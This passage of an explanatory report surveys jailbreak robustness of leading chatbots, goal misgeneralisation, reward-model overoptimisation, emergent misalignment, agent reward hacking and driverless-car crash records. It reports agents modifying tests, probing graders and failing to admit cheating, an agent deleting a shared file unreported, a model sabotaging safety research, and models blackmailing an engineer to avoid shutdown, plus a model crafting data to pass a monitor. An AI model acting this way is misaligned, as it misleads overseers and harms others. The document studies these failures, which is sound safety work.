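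A low attack success rate in a defence's original paper is very weak evidence that the defence is robust, unless the test included adaptive attacks. Results for individual defences are less informative about the best commercial systems, whose developers combine several defences, can watch for repeated attempts and can fix reported weaknesses. Measuring how well this works requires tests of the complete systems.

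### How long expert attackers need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the safeguards of more leading systems than almost anyone else, often in cooperation with their developers. It found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

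The time needed to break a model has nevertheless increased. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. One of its experts broke the earlier model in about 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

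Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's team of attackers, gives further comparisons:

| What differs | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests or biological misuse, on the same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

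Hours of expert time are a rough measure, as Davies admits, because they depend on who is attacking and what they already know. Two models are also too few to establish a steady trend. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is no longer than the best-defended model had lasted earlier, but the earlier record was for biology, and other requests had often taken only minutes. The same article describes another system that gave a recipe for a lethal mixture after thousands of automated prompts.

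### Why spending seems to matter more than capability

In a public contest that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust. A model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). These results give little support to the idea, which Davies says some people held when he began this work, that smarter models would understand a situation well enough to refuse.

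Comparing different kinds of request on the same model gives better evidence, because the model is equally capable throughout. Biological misuse took about 30 times as long to unlock as other harmful requests. Davies attributes this to companies' focus on a narrow set of dangers, for which they use measures such as extra training and separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Some subjects are also easier to protect because fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask about them, but that could hardly explain why companies differ so much on the same subject.

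The argument has gaps. GPQA measures only one kind of capability, and the low correlation might partly reflect which models were in the contest. Davies and the institute also infer companies' effort from the defences they deployed, not from their budgets. A fairer conclusion is that capability alone has not been enough. Howe and colleagues' results suggest that capability still makes targeted work more productive, since larger models learned to resist attacks from fewer examples.

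Greater capability can make a system easier to misuse. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an attacker may be able to communicate with a model in ways that a weaker monitoring model can't understand. Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters relies on a similar gap between the filter and the model. Earlier jailbreaks also tended to make a model's answers worse, but *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites recent research showing that this effect disappears as models become more capable.

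A model's refusals can change quickly while its capability stays the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's flagship model before its release in November 2026. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models tested in the same way had refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and within two weeks OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout. Refusing these requests is easier than resisting a determined attack, but the result fits the view that safeguards depend on specific work and can get worse from one model to the next.

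### FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models. They built the attacks from 67 known techniques, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced attacker.

Each combination had to pass three rounds of testing in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber. It first had to work on at least 4 of 8 harmful requests, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. To count as universal, it finally had to work on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that area. These were the results:

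| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Ordinary testing would have missed most of this difference. The researchers also made the same 360 harmful requests without a jailbreak, ten times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave a harmful answer to one of the 360, Claude Fable 5 to none, and even Grok 4.5 to only 15. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol thus looked equally safe in ordinary use, but nearly half of the expert's 500 attacks worked on Gemini and none worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

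To estimate costs, Timm and colleagues imagined an attacker who tries combinations in random order. The attacker tests each one on a few requests and pays for a longer test only if it works on at least half of them. Roughly:

Cost = price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The calculation also adjusts for successful attacks that are slight variations of each other, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer separate chances of success than ten unrelated ideas.

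The dollar figures are best read as a ranking. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, but the amounts vary. The estimated cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Gemini rises from $581 to about $6,200 if the attacker skips the short test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives $24 as the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok, while the technical report's table gives $206. Neither figure includes the labour of building FAR.AI's tools.

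The announcement also says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every area. The technical report does not support this. Its $58 is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and the random search found none in biology for any of the four models. That exception is informative, because it matches the way that companies had set up their filters. The table compares the cost of a universal jailbreak with the share of plain harmful requests that each system blocked before the model began to answer:

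| Area | Gemini: blocked | Gemini: cost | Grok: blocked | Grok: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 97–100% | none found | 81–83% | none found |
| Chemical | 0–3% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 3–8% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Both companies' models were easy to break except where heavy filtering was in place. Filtering and resistance to attack didn't always match, since Grok's partial filter for chemistry didn't make it hard to break there, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attacks in chemistry although it blocked almost no plain requests at that stage. Still, a model's general capability can't explain why only biology was well protected, because it is the same in every area.

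Grok's development supports the same conclusion. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Timm and colleagues think that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did better because both companies had spent more than a year improving several layers of defence.

### Other tests and later results

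Experts had already broken GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that FAR.AI did not break. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports, based on OpenAI's documentation, that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the model in every round of testing before its launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and apparently left the model's hacking ability intact. Forkast, a trade publication, also reports the institute's findings. OpenAI says it reproduced the attacks and took measures against them.

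The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them.

These results are compatible because the attackers were different. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance, including those an expert had chosen, and deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a system's responses. The institute's experts could study how a system responded and change their approach, as the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* did. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems, so adaptation no longer depends entirely on expert labour.

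A test by the technology company Cisco also found weaknesses in biology, where FAR.AI's random search had found no universal jailbreaks. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. No model resisted completely, and the highest success rate was 88%. Getting answers to individual questions is less serious than finding a universal jailbreak, but the two tests show that results can depend on the choice of test even within one area.

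More recent models still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed in getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Suppose, as a rough guide, that attempts are independent. If each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table adds the number of attempts that would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success:

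| Model | Chemical, per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Biological, per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 50 | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 6.2% | 11 |

Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one attack will probably refuse similar ones, and a company may close the account of someone who keeps trying, so an attacker could need many more attempts. A skilled attacker who learns from each refusal could need fewer. Each success also yields only one harmful answer, and a weapons project would require many.

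The attacker's skill makes a difference. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). Almost three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the rest averaged more than 130 successes each. Every model was broken, at rates ranging from 0.3% of attempts for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

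### Open-weight models

Safeguards are much weaker when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. Users can then cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and run it without separate filters. If someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can't fix the copies already downloaded. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, did much worse in FAR.AI's tests than Grok or Gemini. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. A failure this basic suggests neglect more than a limit of current methods, although better refusal training would give little protection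 against someone willing to alter the weights.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) accounts for this difference in a safety index published that December. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with all safeguards in place, and runs open-weight models itself without separate classifiers. This seems a fair comparison, because a real attacker would also leave the classifiers out.

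Developers might be able to protect a model even after its release by removing dangerous material from its training data, so that it never learns the harmful skill. The UK AI Security Institute says early evidence suggests this can work without damaging useful abilities, but it is unclear how precise or effective the method would be in practice. The defence would also fail if attackers could easily put the missing knowledge back through further training.

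### What it means when nobody finds a jailbreak

FAR.AI's failure to break two models is good news but falls well short of proving them robust. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so about 300,000 could still work. The 500 expert-chosen attacks make such a large number less likely but can't rule it out.

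FAR.AI's automated graders could also have missed some universal jailbreaks. People who checked a sample of 600 responses found that the graders had missed about 24% of the successful attacks, and 33% of those in biology. A few attacks that scored just below the 75% needed to count as universal may therefore have exceeded it. The misses can't be spread evenly across techniques, because one that always worked in biology would then score only 67%, and the graders did find universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3.

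For the unbroken models, Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. The estimate assumes that the attacker searches the same set of combinations at random. The institute's record with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that an expert who adapts each attempt to the last may succeed within hours. Even for random search, $14,200 might discourage a lone attacker but is a small expense for a government or a wealthy criminal group.

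A safeguard can also look strong because it blocks too much. FAR.AI's cost estimates don't account for refusals of harmless requests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of harmless biology prompts in its test, a large loss of usefulness for biologists. In early November 2026 the figure rose to about 57%. Companies can adjust their safeguards after release, so a test result may not hold months later, either for protection or for refusals of harmless requests.

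Because of these limits, the best-defended models do not fully resist error. Preventing catastrophe is a lower standard, and whether models meet it depends heavily on how much effort an attack takes. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat will stop many people who would have tried a public jailbreak for 10 minutes. It also gives a company more time to notice a suspicious user. FAR.AI argues in its announcement that every weakness it found has a known defence, so fixing them needs no scientific breakthrough. That is convincing for common, fixed attacks, because two companies have already stopped them. No comparable result exists for skilled attackers who adapt, and Davies thinks defenders are still a long way from stopping them.

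The benefit to society also depends on which other models people can use. Someone whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5, if it is capable enough for the task, or wait for an open-weight model that is. Strong safeguards on the leading models would then mainly delay misuse, giving governments and companies time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". In its report on models up to late 2025, it estimated that closed models were four to eight months ahead of open-weight ones. F5 reported in August 2026 that open-weight models were catching up in capability but not in security.

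## Learned goals and learned judges under pressure

Attacks on chatbots, image classifiers and Go programs require someone trying to make the system fail, but two other kinds of failure can arise from ordinary training. A system may learn a goal that only resembles the intended one, or it may learn to exploit the errors of a second learned system that scores its work. Both matter more than misclassified images do for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

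### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts at the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward matched the designers' aim exactly. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

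In the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still navigated skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. They had learned to go right, which had earned the same rewards as getting the coin throughout training.

An agent that heads right will often touch the coin by accident, so raw scores can hide the failure. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed a coin, it kept moving right.

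Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere. This remedy is easy to apply, but designers have to know what to vary. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout, which taught the agents to handle new obstacles but nothing about the coin.

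An agent can also learn to treat a means to the intended goal as a goal in itself. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.

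### Telling a wrong aim from confusion

An agent with the wrong goal still succeeds at something, unlike a confused agent, so researchers can guess its goal and test the guess in a new situation. The CoinRun agents, for example, might have been heading for the wall rather than simply to the right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent went through and kept going.

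These agents also contained a "critic", which estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses moves. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The critic and the move-choosing component had thus learned different wrong aims, so it can be misleading to say that a network has a single true goal.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. It compares two explanations of the path that a system takes:

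P(path | agent) = sum over goals g of P(g) × P(path | pursuing g)

P(path | device) = sum over rules r of P(r) × P(path | following r)

A "device" here is any rule for choosing moves, whether or not it serves a goal. If the system earns little reward but the agent explanation fits its path better than the device explanation, it is pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers tried this test on a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system was pursuing a goal when the system went to where its goal used to be, and 0.07 when the system had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. The test is impractical for large systems because it requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and the calculation soon becomes too big. Researchers who study language models therefore have to rely on behavioural tests like the passable wall.

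### Optimising against a learned judge

People can't score millions of answers, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train a language model to get high scores from the reward model. This favours good answers, but also bad ones that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the balance between the two changes during training.

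Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model's weights. In both cases, the researchers measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

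KL = average of ln( new probability of an answer / old probability )

The average is over answers from the new model. A KL of 4 means its typical answer is about 55 times as probable as it was under the original model. For best-of-n sampling, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)

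Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β ln d)

The constant α reflects how fast the true score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the judge's errors pull it down later. Their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve, chosen using values of n up to 1,000, then predicted results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is unreliable very close to the starting point.

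Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling. Suppose also that the proxy score is 1.2d, since proxy scores in the experiments rose roughly in proportion to d, although no simple formula fitted them well.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
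| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here, or about 150 answers. By 60,000 answers, the true score has lost a third of its gain, while the proxy score is at its highest. A developer who saw only the proxy scores would have no sign of the decline.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, for instance, the judge may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Training against the judge thus creates a distribution shift towards answers the judge overrates. Random error in the judge can't explain the fall. If the judge's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point from the judge would bring half a point of true quality on average. True quality would rise more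 slowly than the score, but it would never fall.

### What moves the peak

Developers often limit this effect by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

Training reward = proxy score − λ × KL

In the example above, setting λ to 0.3 would make d = 2 the best choice for the language model, which is where the true score peaks. Setting it to 0.2 would make d = 3 the best choice, where the true score is only 0.75. The right penalty depends on β, which a developer can't calculate without knowing the true scores.

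Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, it raised the proxy score but not the true score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty that limits the damage from a bad judge is still useful to a developer who has no better judge.

As Gao and colleagues increased the proxy judge's size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β fell smoothly and the peak rose. In the example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 would raise the peak from 1 to 1.25 and move it from about 150 answers to about 1,400. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, judges of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as many comparisons gave a much better judge, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

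A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the judge no more than one with 1.2 billion, though it gained less from training because it performed better to begin with. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much more capable models.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with these methods. A limited set of preferences is an imperfect guide to what people want, whether or not a separate model learns from it first.

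### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior on a wide range of other tasks. After Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Kwon's *Emergent Misalignment* quotes one such answer, that AI should enslave humans. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

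*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour after further training, where the prompts are outside the subject of that training, the content of the answers is too, and the model's behaviour has really changed. This definition usefully excludes a model that has learned to insert bad code everywhere, which would fail the second condition. The paper also criticises the usual measure, a single rate of misaligned answers, because it doesn't show what kinds of behaviour are involved.

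As in CoinRun, the training examples fit more than one rule. Examples of insecure code fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be malicious", and training can settle on the broad one. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that the broad solution fits the training data better and is more stable when the model is perturbed. Models could learn the narrow one if the researchers added a KL penalty. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* favours an explanation based on characters. A language model first learns to imitate many kinds of people, and later examples of covert harm are evidence that the assistant it should imitate is malicious. The analogy with CoinRun is imperfect because the coin was a correct reward, while insecure code is a bad example to begin with.

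Cheating in training can spread in the same way. The researcher Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, about a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks while Anthropic was training it. When Anthropic later used it for safety research in a real codebase, the model tried to sabotage the work. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar spread, from cheating that does little harm to cheating on tasks with much higher stakes.

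Companies screen training data for harmful material, but screening can miss some of it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in October 2026. Researchers told a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model and still pass an automated monitor similar to those the company uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded. The researchers call the test deliberately one-sided, and nobody deployed the resulting models. Screening is also only one of Anthropic's defences. Passing a screen is therefore weak evidence that data is harmless when its author could practise against that screen.

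*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* lists three methods that suppress emergent misalignment on the standard tests: mixing in other data, further training on helpful and harmless behaviour, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour. Given the criticism of those tests, a low score doesn't establish that the misalignment is gone.

### How often current agents cheat

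Agents that use software tools can exploit a judge more directly. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the research organisation METR, describes models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. This behaviour, called reward hacking, is now much rarer in some models than in others.

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as an average over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example. An agent whose task was to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. These are some of the December 2026 results, with the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash from Faisal:

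| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Training capable agents with current methods therefore doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. But the rates depend heavily on the task. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

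Telling models not to cheat can reduce cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts. With no instruction about cheating, 37.1% of apparent successes involved it. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when instructed not to. The kind of cheating also changed, from looking up solutions online to probing the systems that ran the test.

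Closing the loopholes themselves can work better. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes to the environment cut cheating from about 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%, and the models still completed as many tasks. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that training suppresses cheating only while models can still find an honest solution. If so, models that rarely cheat on everyday tasks may cheat more on the difficult work people most want advanced AI to do.

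A low rate may also mean that a model has recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They are a reason not to assume that a rate measured in a test will hold outside it, though they don't show that Gray Swan's figures are wrong.

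### The comparison with adversarial examples

Some alignment researchers regard these failures and adversarial examples as one problem. Training against a reward model searches for high-scoring answers, much as an attack searches for harmful changes to an image, and it finds some answers that the reward model overrates. β falls as the judge gets larger, which Gao and colleagues themselves interpret as the judge becoming more robust. If the problems are the same, the slow progress on image classifiers is a bad sign for every alignment method that relies on a learned judge. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that designers should make automated tests for agents secure from the start, because agents cheat without any encouragement.

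Critics reply that pressure from training is easier to handle than an attacker. Developers can have people label the answers a model is currently giving, retrain the judge on those labels and continue. The judge has to be right only about those answers, and its other weaknesses do no harm if the model never learns to exploit them. On this view, a judge that lacks robustness requires more human labels but does not make the method fail.

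The order of events supports this reply. KataGo's defences stayed fixed while each new adversary trained, but a developer training a model acts last and can return to an earlier version if the latest one has learned to fool the judge.

Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough idea of how much retraining could help. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and retrains the judge before each one, the true score becomes:

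R = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true score with a single judge peaks at about 1.36, when d is 2.7. With four stages, the peak is four times as high, about 5.4, and occurs when d is four times as large. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each retrained judge is as good in its new conditions as the first was at the start. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the stages become very short.

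The number of labels needed could still be a serious obstacle. If a judge learned about bad answers as narrowly as KataGo learned about rings, it would need a correction for nearly every variation. Correction also requires people who can tell that an answer is bad, and people make mistakes, unlike the gold model, which was right by definition. In an early experiment with human feedback, which Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand learned to look as though it was grasping a ball.

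The critics' reply was more convincing when models could only drift towards a judge's errors. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Current agents often reason about a shortcut before they take it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Developers have something to detect and correct when such reasoning is visible, but much less if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

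Developers can correct many failures once they have measured them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic began assessing alignment during training with its Claude 4 models and found problems including a tendency to take harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In later work, Anthropic used AI agents as automated researchers to find training methods that reduced ten known alignment failures, each of which already had a test that could detect it. The agents' methods did better than ideas from experienced researchers, preserved the models' abilities and worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

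Reward hacking, then, involves the same weakness as adversarial examples, but its threat model usually favours the defender more. This advantage shrinks when the judge has to stay fixed, as a monitor often does while a system is in use. Anthropic's data-screening test was a full adversarial attack, in which the attacker could query a fixed judge and try again.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different problem, because nobody searched for a bad place to put the coin, and a small amount of variety in training was enough to fix the agents' aim. In that respect it is closer to the pneumonia detector that could rely on recognising the hospital. But correcting errors as they appear can't help, because the CoinRun agents made no errors in training that would have revealed their aim. Developers have to guess in advance which conditions will separate the intended aim from the learned one. That may become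 harder as new abilities let systems reach situations that no earlier system could.

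## The record of systems in everyday use

Everyday use exposes a system to situations that nobody thought to test, and lasts long enough for rare failures to appear. It also shows how much harm those failures do, which is hard to judge from a benchmark. But a good record can mislead. KataGo had beaten strong players for years before anyone trained an adversary against it, and real attackers may likewise not yet have tried to exploit the systems now in use. Operators also choose the conditions in which their systems run, and they are usually the first to learn of a failure and have little interest in disclosing it.

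### When driverless cars arrived

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. Brin's forecast was therefore about three years too early for one metropolitan area and much further out for most of the world. Argo AI, Ford's self-driving partner, closed in 2022. Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car.

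Google said that by August 2012 its test cars had driven 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident, with a person ready to take over. Waymo did not let the public ride with nobody at the wheel until eight years later, which suggests that rare situations, rather than ordinary driving, caused most of the delay.

### Crash rates against human drivers

The best independent figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and had 64 crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, a reduction of 68%. Allowing for chance, the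 true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, so luck does not explain the result.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more than five times as many miles, including most of those in the IIHS study:

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021–2024 | to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | about 50 million | over 270 million |
| Metropolitan areas | 4 | 5 |
| Police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer | not given |
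| Crashes with an injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | not given | 95% fewer |

The close match on injuries is reassuring, because a company has an obvious interest in comparisons that flatter it. IIHS had to filter the crash reports to make its own comparison fair, because until 2025 companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then read the descriptions of the remaining 736, which came from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them. Another team might have judged differently. But many people don't report crashes even when they should, which makes human drivers look better than they are.

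Waymo's cars also cause few of the crashes they are in. The full study, *Rise of the machines* (lead author Eric Teoh of IIHS), found that the cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The advantage varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. The data on deaths are also limited. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average human driving would result in only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

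These results cover only Waymo. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, but could not tell whether that was high or low for the distance driven. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of withholding footage. Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

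### A robust driver or a well-protected one

Waymo's cars are Level 4, meaning they need no human supervision but only under certain conditions. They drive on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo opens its service in each city in stages, first to employees, then to invited riders and finally to everyone. In Dallas the service was open to everyone by August 2026, but Waymo had not begun driverless testing on the freeways. No one has built a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere a person can.

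The cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so an image that fools the cameras may not fool the other sensors. In uncertain situations, a car can send a request to remote staff, who answer a question or suggest a path while the car keeps control of the driving. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars handled thousands of dark traffic lights correctly, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that staff could not keep up, and some cars blocked junctions until the company suspended the service.

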